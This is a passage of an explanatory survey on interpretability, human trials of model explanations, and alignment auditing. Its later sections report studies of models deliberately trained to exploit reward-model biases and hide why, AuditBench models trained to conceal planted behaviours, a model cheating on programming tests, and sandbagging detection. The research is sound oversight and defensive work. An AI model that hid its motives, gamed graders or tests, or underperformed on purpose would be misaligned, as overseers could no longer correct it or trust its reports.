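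Deleting knowledge is harder to verify than changing an answer. "Unlearning" methods train a model to lose dangerous knowledge, and researchers usually grade them by how far the model's accuracy falls on questions about it. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap took publicly available models that had been trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and those that generalised seemed to work like a backdoor, a planted mechanism that changes the model's behaviour when certain content appears. The models gave fewer right answers, as intended, but someone who kept the mechanism from activating might be able to recover the hidden knowledge.

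## Experiments with people who use explanations

Researchers need experiments with people to find out whether an interpretation helps its readers. They can test whether it is faithful, or use it to change a model, without asking anyone else to read it. Some experiments measure simulatability, which is how well people can predict what the model will do. Others measure whether people notice the model's mistakes, or whether they make better decisions with an explanation than without one.

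Most of this work is about appropriate reliance, which means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An explanation can increase the number of good decisions without making reliance more appropriate. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right, and accepts 80% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. She makes 68 correct decisions, accepting 64 right recommendations and rejecting 4 wrong ones. The bank then adds explanations, and she starts accepting 90% of each group. She now makes 74 correct decisions, but she is no better at telling good advice from bad. The number rose because most of the recommendations are right, and it would reach 80 if she accepted them all without reading them.

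### Flat prices and a transparent formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model. The model was a formula that multiplied each feature of a flat by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. For ordinary flats, both versions gave the same rounded predictions, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

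The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the predictions, but they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature version with its formula hidden. On ordinary flats the model was more accurate than the participants, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

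The last two flats were unusual. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms the flat had, so it overpriced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. People who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than people who did not, although they could in principle have worked it out from the formula. On a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, those who saw the formula also made worse estimates, and people who had no model did best.

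A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results. The other two experiments help to explain them. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, and revised their estimates afterwards. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice,

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

where $u_1$ is the first estimate, $m$ the model's prediction and $u_2$ the final estimate. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same for the clear two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. However, people who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked at each flat for themselves.

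In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note about a flat's unusual layout. Showing these participants the formula did essentially no harm, which suggests that the formula had distracted people from the flat. Too much detail can also make a model harder to predict. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight terms of the formula were worse at guessing its output than people who saw no formula.

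These results weaken the argument that readable models solve the problem of explanation. Participants saw the model's own formula, so the explanation was perfectly faithful, but seeing it made them worse at catching a serious error. However, they were lay people paid a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to study the formula. An estate agent who used the same model every day might learn its weakness.

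### Explanations against a confidence score

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, paid people for accuracy. They also noticed that in each earlier study that had found explanations helpful, the model alone did better than the person and the model together. For example, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. With a model's explained advice they reached 74.6%, but the model alone scored 87%. Like the loan officer, they could have improved just by deferring to the model more often.

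Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the model and an average person were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the American law school entrance test. The comparison group saw the model's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which highlighted the influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer. On the reviews, the model was right 84% of the time and participants needed at least 90% accuracy to earn the main bonus, so nobody could earn it by always agreeing with the model.

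People working with the model were more accurate than either alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not measurably improve their accuracy. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the model's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

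The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. The model mostly made mistakes on reviews that people found easy, and participants got feedback after every answer, so they may have learned to distrust the model. Explanations may therefore do less harm when people know enough to see that the advice is wrong.

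Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer whenever the model was unsure. This made people less inclined to agree with the model in those cases, but it did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. Explanations written by a person instead of a program made no significant difference either, so the poor quality of automatic highlighting was apparently not the only problem.

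### Clinicians and biased models

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial in which Jabbour and colleagues used deliberately biased models to test whether professionals do better, given that they know the subject and have more reason to be careful. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes.

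Without a model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one, such as a model that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which marked the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. The changes from 73%, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
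|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

According to the University of Michigan article, the explanations of the biased models highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia. Yet showing clinicians these explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the accuracy they had lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. Even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than if they had never seen the biased model.

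An explanation should expose a bias like the one in this trial, as in the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. But the clinician has to recognise that a highlighted bone is a sign of bias, and a busy clinician may notice only that the model used the X-ray.

Other medical evidence points the same way, although much of it is weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a map of the important pixels. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The surgeons worked through the three conditions in that order, so any benefit from rereading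 the scans would have raised their accuracy with the map.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped, but its cases included only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people agree with it more often also makes them more accurate, even an explanation with no connection to the patient. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice could have different effects and recommends testing it.

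### Data scientists and their own tools

People who build models, by contrast, use explanations to find faults before anyone relies on the model. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income from census data. Each had one standard tool, either the feature attribution method SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM), which is a readable model that adds together a separate curve for each feature.

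The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. Both tools then showed a sudden jump in predicted income at 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything wrong. One of the others remarked that 38 had the greatest positive influence and that this "makes sense". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

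No group in this study worked without a tool, so the study does not show whether the tools helped or hindered. A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience had a better comparison. Half saw the normal charts, and the other half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The second group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it just as ready for release and voiced suspicions no more often. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for release.

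GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less tiring, whether or not the names were scrambled. Experienced participants were also less easily misled. These results support choosing a clearer tool and training the people who use it. But several participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available, and a clearer chart would not remove that reason for trust.

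### Explanations from language models

A chatbot normally gives reasons for its answers without being asked. These reasons argue that the answer is right and need not describe how the model reached it, so they may be plausible without being faithful. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested their effect in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. The questions were hard factual ones, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each participant saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, half of them wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without links to three sources. The last column averages people's accuracy over the right and wrong answers:

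| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

As in older experiments, explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, so accuracy rose slightly. Sources raised accuracy more because they made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. People often agreed with wrong answers partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right.

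The reason sources worked is less clear. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click them. Those who clicked may have been more careful people, but they could also check the answer against the source. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every source a chatbot cites.

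Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The comparison includes only three inconsistent explanations, each for a different question, so the questions may account for some of the difference.

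Kim and colleagues generated the answers in the summer of 2024 and kept each to one paragraph. Newer models often show long reasoning, which gives a careful reader more chances to spot an error but also takes longer to check. The experiment does not show which effect is larger.

### What people say about an explanation

Many studies only ask people whether they trust or like an explanation, which is much easier than measuring their decisions, but the answers are a poor guide to how useful the explanation is. When Theta gave an explanation without sources, participants rated the quality of its justification at 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. The explanations also made participants less curious about wrong answers, which they most needed to check. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, 65.3% said they would probably ask a follow-up question, compared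 with 27.6% when it came with one.

Bansal and colleagues found a similar gap between perceived usefulness and accuracy. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw human-written explanations said the model's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence. On the logic questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. Accuracy did not differ significantly on either task.

How much people say they trust a model can also differ from how much they rely on it. In the first experiment on apartment prices, people said they were a quarter of a point more confident, on a five-point scale, in the clear two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but their own estimates were equally close to the predictions of both. A company that only surveyed its users would have wrongly concluded that transparency increased reliance.

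If a model is much better than its users, persuading them to trust and follow it will improve their decisions. A survey might detect this, but it would give the same encouraging result for a persuasive explanation of a bad model. To tell the two apart, researchers have to include cases where the model is wrong and count how often people reject its advice. They also need a comparison group that sees the model's prediction and confidence without the explanation, because that information alone often provides most of the benefit.

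### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

In all these experiments, people had to judge a model's answer on the spot. Explanations have worked better as teaching material. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the system for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

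AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations and comparing how they turn out. Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and a worse one that it had considered, and recorded the network's activations at each step of both. They then searched for a direction $v$ that satisfied

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ is the activation at step $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ the activation at the same step of the worse line. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and was (3, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 4) in the other. The direction (1, 0) would give 3 and 1, so it would satisfy the condition. Real activations have many more numbers, and the researchers looked for a $v$ with as few non-zero entries as possible. Each such direction is a candidate for something that AlphaZero was trying to increase.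 Reversing the inequality finds things it was trying to avoid.

Most candidates were of no use for teaching, so the researchers filtered them:

- They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that the system had learned late.
- They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked whether it improved on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
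- They checked whether they could rebuild the direction more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's own games than from activations on games between human grandmasters. This removed 27.1% of the rest, as probably already familiar to people.

The four grandmasters had all held a world championship title. Each solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts for them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

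| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated to the same square. The weakness later made it worth giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which goes against ordinary chess principles.

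Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and with only four participants it can't show more than that. They note that the grandmasters may have improved just by learning to look for stranger moves. When they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they tested for this kind of effect by comparing puzzles on one concept with randomly chosen positions, but they didn't make that comparison with the grandmasters. If studying random AlphaZero games had helped the grandmasters as much, the search for concepts would have contributed nothing to their improvement.

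Orgad and colleagues list the study among the small share of interpretability work that both proposes a concrete use and tests it. The study also shows that an interpretation does not have to be in words. Its researchers say they can describe the concepts only roughly, yet people who already knew chess very well could apparently learn from examples.

Some independent evidence suggests that strong chess networks go beyond human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may represent ideas that people don't have, or familiar ideas in a form that the detector misses.

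### Findings that scientists can test

AlphaZero's own calculation is the best available way to judge a chess move, but a scientific idea drawn from a model has to be tested by experiment. In 2023, Felix Wong, James Collins and others at MIT tested such ideas about antibiotics. They trained networks to predict which compounds would kill the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, and identified the part of each promising molecule that accounted for the prediction. They used these parts to find a new structural class of antibiotics, and a compound from that class reduced drug-resistant infections in mice.

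Laboratory tests could expose a wrong suggestion, as with attribution scores for genomes. But clinicians who see a model's explanation of an X-ray usually have to decide how to treat the patient before they can find out whether the model was right.

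## Auditing exercises with hidden faults

Researchers can test a whole audit by planting a fault in a model and giving the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is. As with planted circuits, the researchers know the right answer, so they can check the investigators' report against it. The exercise also tests whether the investigators think to look in the right place.

### A model that exploits its grader

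Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known exercise, by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They wanted a model with one hidden motive behind many odd habits. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgement and scores their answers. Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. Some were more harmful, such as a bias against telling users to see a doctor.

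The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed the 52 biases as common to all reward models. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of them and never to admit why. The model also exploited the other five, and some new ones that the researchers introduced only during testing. The only link between these habits is the model's belief that reward models score them highly, which is good evidence that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it thought would score well.

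Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been made. Three could search a representative sample of the training data, while the fourth could not see any of it. After a period of open-ended investigation, the researchers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours. The team had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. The three teams with access to training data traced the behaviour to reward-model biases and identified all 52, but the fourth team failed.

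### How much interpretability contributed

The successful teams all found the few training documents about the biases. They could then read the list of biases or ask the model about reward models.

Ordinary questioning produced clues but no solution. The model included chocolate in a sushi recipe, with the explanation that it added depth of flavour. When asked to rate its personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the opening words of its answer in the form of private notes, the rest of the answer sometimes revealed that the model was avoiding any mention of reward models.

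The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until they found one that responded to text about reward-model biases. Anthropic later found the same documents just as well by using that sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. The SAE result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that the method had uncovered something hidden in the model.

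The SAE did have an advantage when the investigation started from a particular behaviour. Searching the training data for a chocolate omelette only finds more recipes. But the features active while the model wrote such a recipe included some for reward-model biases, and the researchers showed, by switching these features on and off, that they caused the model to add chocolate.

Even this success depended on the SAE's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that in later tests with automated auditors, an SAE helped if it had been trained on data that included the documents about the invented study; otherwise the auditors failed. An outside auditor who can't see a company's training data could not build the more useful SAE.

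Four teams are too few for firm conclusions, and the team without data might have failed even with it. The exercise was also easier in one respect than a real audit might be, since a real fault may have no small set of documents that explains it.

### Automated auditors and natural language autoencoders

People can attempt an exercise like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a language model agent can repeat it without remembering earlier attempts. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, and it solved the case in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

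Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same faulty model to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text. They trained the NLA and a comparison SAE only on generic text, without the documents about the Oxford study. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the original exercise. A report counted as a success if it established that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

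Anthropic reports that agents with no access to training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and then read an NLA description of this as a known reward-model bias. Some descriptions mentioned the Oxford study. The NLA's own training text never did, but the NLA started as a copy of the faulty model, so it could draw on what that model had learned.

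NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not agents that could search only the pretraining data, the general text from the first stage of training. The planted documents were in the pretraining data, and these agents usually found them almost at once by searching for "reward model". They did better than the agents with access to all the data, which assumed that the fault came from later training and looked there first. The SAE did not reliably help in any of these conditions. It had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that linked them.

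NLAs may do less well on an unfamiliar model than they did here, for two reasons. First, the researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and a real auditor would not know which layer to choose. Second, the researchers changed the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, after finding that the old rules undervalued it. The change seems reasonable, but it favours the kind of evidence an NLA provides.

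### AuditBench

A single faulty model is a narrow test of a tool, since the tool may happen to suit that model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 faulty models, all made from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to admit to it.

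Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour in models by training them either on 3,000 example conversations that showed it, mixed with ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They report that the models trained on documents at first confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and the models trained on conversations in response to about 9%. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder training used only examples of discreet answers. The stronger kind also penalised confessions, and cut the rates to about 2% and 1% respectively.

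The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. This is generous, because nine false accusations cost nothing. Some of the average success rates were:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
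| None | 35.5% |
| Making the target continue plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's answers for it, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
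| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals. One of them revealed the target's favouritism towards Anthropic, which chat alone rarely found and no interpretability tool helped to find. When Sheshadri and colleagues made the target write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried users from different companies and saw that the target treated them differently. It found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

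The five interpretability tools helped most with the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and only mildly trained against confessing. The tools' average success rate on these was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the tools averaged three to four points less than chat alone. The hardest targets combined this stronger training with training on example conversations. On those, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

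### Good tools that don't help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by asking a judge model whether the tool's output contained enough information to identify the fault. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the problem was that in two-thirds of the runs where the agent could make the target continue plain text, it never did. The helper model solved this by generating many varied prompts without relying on the agent to suggest them.

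Other tools misled the agent. Steering targets towards honesty often made them report faults they did not have, which the agent wasted time on. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with only chat. Half of the agents with summaries devoted their questions to ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. SAE features about the input and output formats of programming problems were active in this target, a strong hint. The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for cheating.

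A stronger investigator would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, so the rates for Haiku 4.5 may understate what the tools can do now. The gap still matters for judging new methods, because most published faithfulness tests correspond to the test without an agent. A method can pass them and still fail to help an investigator who has to choose what to look at.

### Models trained to report their own faults

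An alternative is to train the faulty model to confess. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, started from one base model and made hundreds of copies, each with a known planted behaviour. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of added weights, so that any copy with the adapter attached would describe its own behaviour. The adapter $A$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\right]$$

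where $M$ is the base model, $\Delta_i$ the change that planted behaviour $i$, $x$ a question such as whether the model has any unusual habits, and $y$ a correct description of behaviour $i$. The same $A$ has to work for every $\Delta_i$, so it can't just memorise one confession. A second round of training taught it to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.

On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool, but the best tool reached 58.0% in the revised AuditBench results, so the adapter's lead is very small. The adapter has a clearer advantage over methods that read activations, the best of which reached 44% in the same comparison.

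They also tested the adapter on a Llama version of Marks and colleagues' faulty model. Across 100 questions, the model's answers revealed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without the adapter. The answers never mentioned the biases' common cause, the model's attempt to get high scores from a reward model. In the original exercise, by contrast, NLAs helped agents find the common cause but did not significantly increase the number of biases they found.

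The harder test was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. In an earlier exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, ten detection methods had failed to identify sandbagging models reliably. With the adapter attached, two of these models reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for comparable models that were not sandbagging. If one model in 20 sandbags, a single answer that reports sandbagging would raise the probability that a model is sandbagging from 5% to only about 10%. Averaging over many answers should give stronger evidence, though two models are too few to show how much stronger.

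False reports are the method's main weakness. When a model has none of the behaviours from the adapter's training, the adapter tends to report some of them anyway. The choice of training models also affects the reports. Including 100 models with harmless roles, such as a safety-conscious medical expert, in the training reduced correct reports on AuditBench from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%, probably because it biased the adapter towards harmless answers.

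Shenoy and colleagues find that adding one fixed vector at a single layer more than doubles the rate of correct reports, which suggests that the information was already in the model in a form it could easily put into words. They do not claim that the model is introspecting in a strict sense.

### Access to the model and its history

These results show some of what an outsider needs to trust an audit. The procedure has to be repeatable, because the same agent with the same tools often succeeds in one run and fails in the next. The outsider also has to know the procedure's error rates, including how often it reports a fault in a sound model, and needs a record of what the auditor examined. A list of available tools is not enough, because in some runs AuditBench agents never used text completion even though they had access to it.

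People disagree more about how much access an auditor needs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the weights and activations and may train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers such things as training data, code and the company's own test results.

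Their main argument is that a finite number of questions can reveal a fault but can't rule one out without further assumptions. A developer who knows the questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem. With white-box access, an auditor can train a copy of the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability comes back, or look for evidence that the model doesn't represent something. For instance, if no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. That would be better evidence than many sample conversations, although the classifier might be too weak to find information that the model does use.

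*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for any audit. Such testing provides direct evidence of how the system behaves, works for any kind of model and carries less risk of leaks. This position is compatible with Casper's view, and the paper does not settle when auditors need more than black-box testing.

AuditBench is a stronger challenge to Casper and colleagues, because its best tools used no activations. But those tools made the target model write the user's side of a conversation or continue text outside a conversation. A company's public chatbot may not allow either, so an auditor might need more than a customer's access to use them. The Marks exercise is better evidence for showing auditors the training data than for showing them activations.

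Companies object that wider access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run their programs on the company's own servers without copying the weights, or work on the premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites.

### Explanations chosen by an interested party

Someone who can't examine a model has to rely on explanations from its owner. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that such explanations cannot settle a dispute when the owner has an interest in the outcome. The argument concerns explanations of single decisions, such as feature attributions and counterfactual explanations, which state a change that would have led to a different decision.

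The bank in the lending example can choose which explanation to give. On a standard German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. The applicant might have got the loan with £10,000 more income, or with a different postcode. If both are true, the bank can tell her only about the income without lying.

The owner can also choose the attribution method, its settings, the group of people with whom it compares the applicant, and the model itself, all of which can affect the explanation. Popular attribution methods can disagree completely about the same decision. In a small artificial example, Bordt and colleagues changed only the comparison group, and nearly all the credit for the decision moved from one feature to another. In a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions,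 yet the explanations for the same patient differed.

A regulator could demand to check the explanations, but checking them requires at least permission to query the model. Bordt and colleagues point out that a regulator with that permission can ignore the explanations and test for discrimination directly.

In *ExpProof* (2025), the owner commits to one model in advance, using a cryptographic method that exposes any later substitution, and then proves that it computed each explanation from that model with an agreed algorithm. The proof reveals nothing else about the model. This prevents a bank from showing the regulator one model and using another. It doesn't help if the bank chose an algorithm whose explanations rarely mention postcodes for that reason, so someone else would have to choose the algorithm. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026)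 similarly defines cherry-picking against a specification that is fixed before anyone sees the results.

Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. A court may not need one, because anyone who can run the model can get a definite answer to whether the applicant would have got the loan at another address. Their criticism also doesn't apply when everyone wants the same thing, such as when a company debugs its own model.

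The argument seems to apply to auditors as well as explanations. A company that can choose among several auditors, or publish only the audits it likes, has much the same freedom as the bank. Casper and colleagues describe how American law deals with this in finance, where auditors must follow independence rules that regulators enforce. When they wrote, AI audits had no widely adopted norms. Anthropic staff or research fellows carried out most of the exercises described here, but they released the AuditBench models and the introspection adapters, so others can repeat those tests.

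### Planted faults, natural faults and clean reports

Success on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, easily readable part of its activations, whereas a fault that develops throughout training may be more diffuse. The investigators also know that there is a fault to find. But planted faults may be harder to find in one respect, because researchers train the models to hide them, while many natural faults are probably not hidden.

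A clean report is weak evidence even if the error rates do carry over. Let $p$ be the probability of a fault before the audit and $d$ the chance that the audit finds a fault that exists. If the auditor never accuses a sound model, the probability of a fault after a clean report is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$, the probability before the audit that a model has a hidden fault, is 10%. If the audit has the 58.0% success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, a clean report lowers that probability to about 4.5%. At the 22.2% average on the hardest models, a clean report lowers it only to 8%. If the audit also wrongly flags some sound models, a clean report is weaker evidence, because fewer sound models receive one.

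Repeating an audit helps less than it would if each attempt had an independent chance of success, because the same investigator tends to miss the same faults. Ten independent attempts, each with a 22.2% chance of success, would all miss the fault only about 8% of the time. With chat alone, the AuditBench agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but on one of the models that opposed AI regulation, it found the fault in only one of 16.

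## Surveys of what interpretability research has changed

An interpretability method can pass faithfulness tests, and even help in an audit, without changing what anyone outside the field does. To find out how much influence the field has had, researchers have counted citations, surveyed their colleagues and interviewed people who tried the tools at work.

### Citations and opinions

In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues measured the influence of interpretability on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text and speech. They collected 185,384 papers, made up of all those from the field's two main conferences between 2018 and 2023 and the papers that cited them or that they cited, and used a classifier to sort them by topic. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

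Most citations to interpretability papers came from papers on other topics, and a random interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper. Among survey respondents who worked on other topics, 60% said interpretability gave them research ideas, and 65% said it changed how they thought about what models can and can't do. Most respondents thought the previous five years' progress would have been slower without it, but still possible. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did.

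Orgad and colleagues summarise this influence as mostly conceptual, because most of the citations do not credit interpretability with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates models. The original results from Mosbach and colleagues are more mixed. According to labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar, 28 of the 50 most-cited papers on other topics were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper. But among papers on other topics that were strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, more than a third proposed a new method.

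That last figure probably overstates the influence of interpretations, because the study counted any analysis of how models behave. Many of the new methods for reducing bias, for example, cite datasets that measure stereotypes, which can show that a model is biased but not how the network produces the bias. The study may also have missed some of the influence of interpretations, because it left out the big machine learning conferences and the blog posts where much of the research on circuits appeared.

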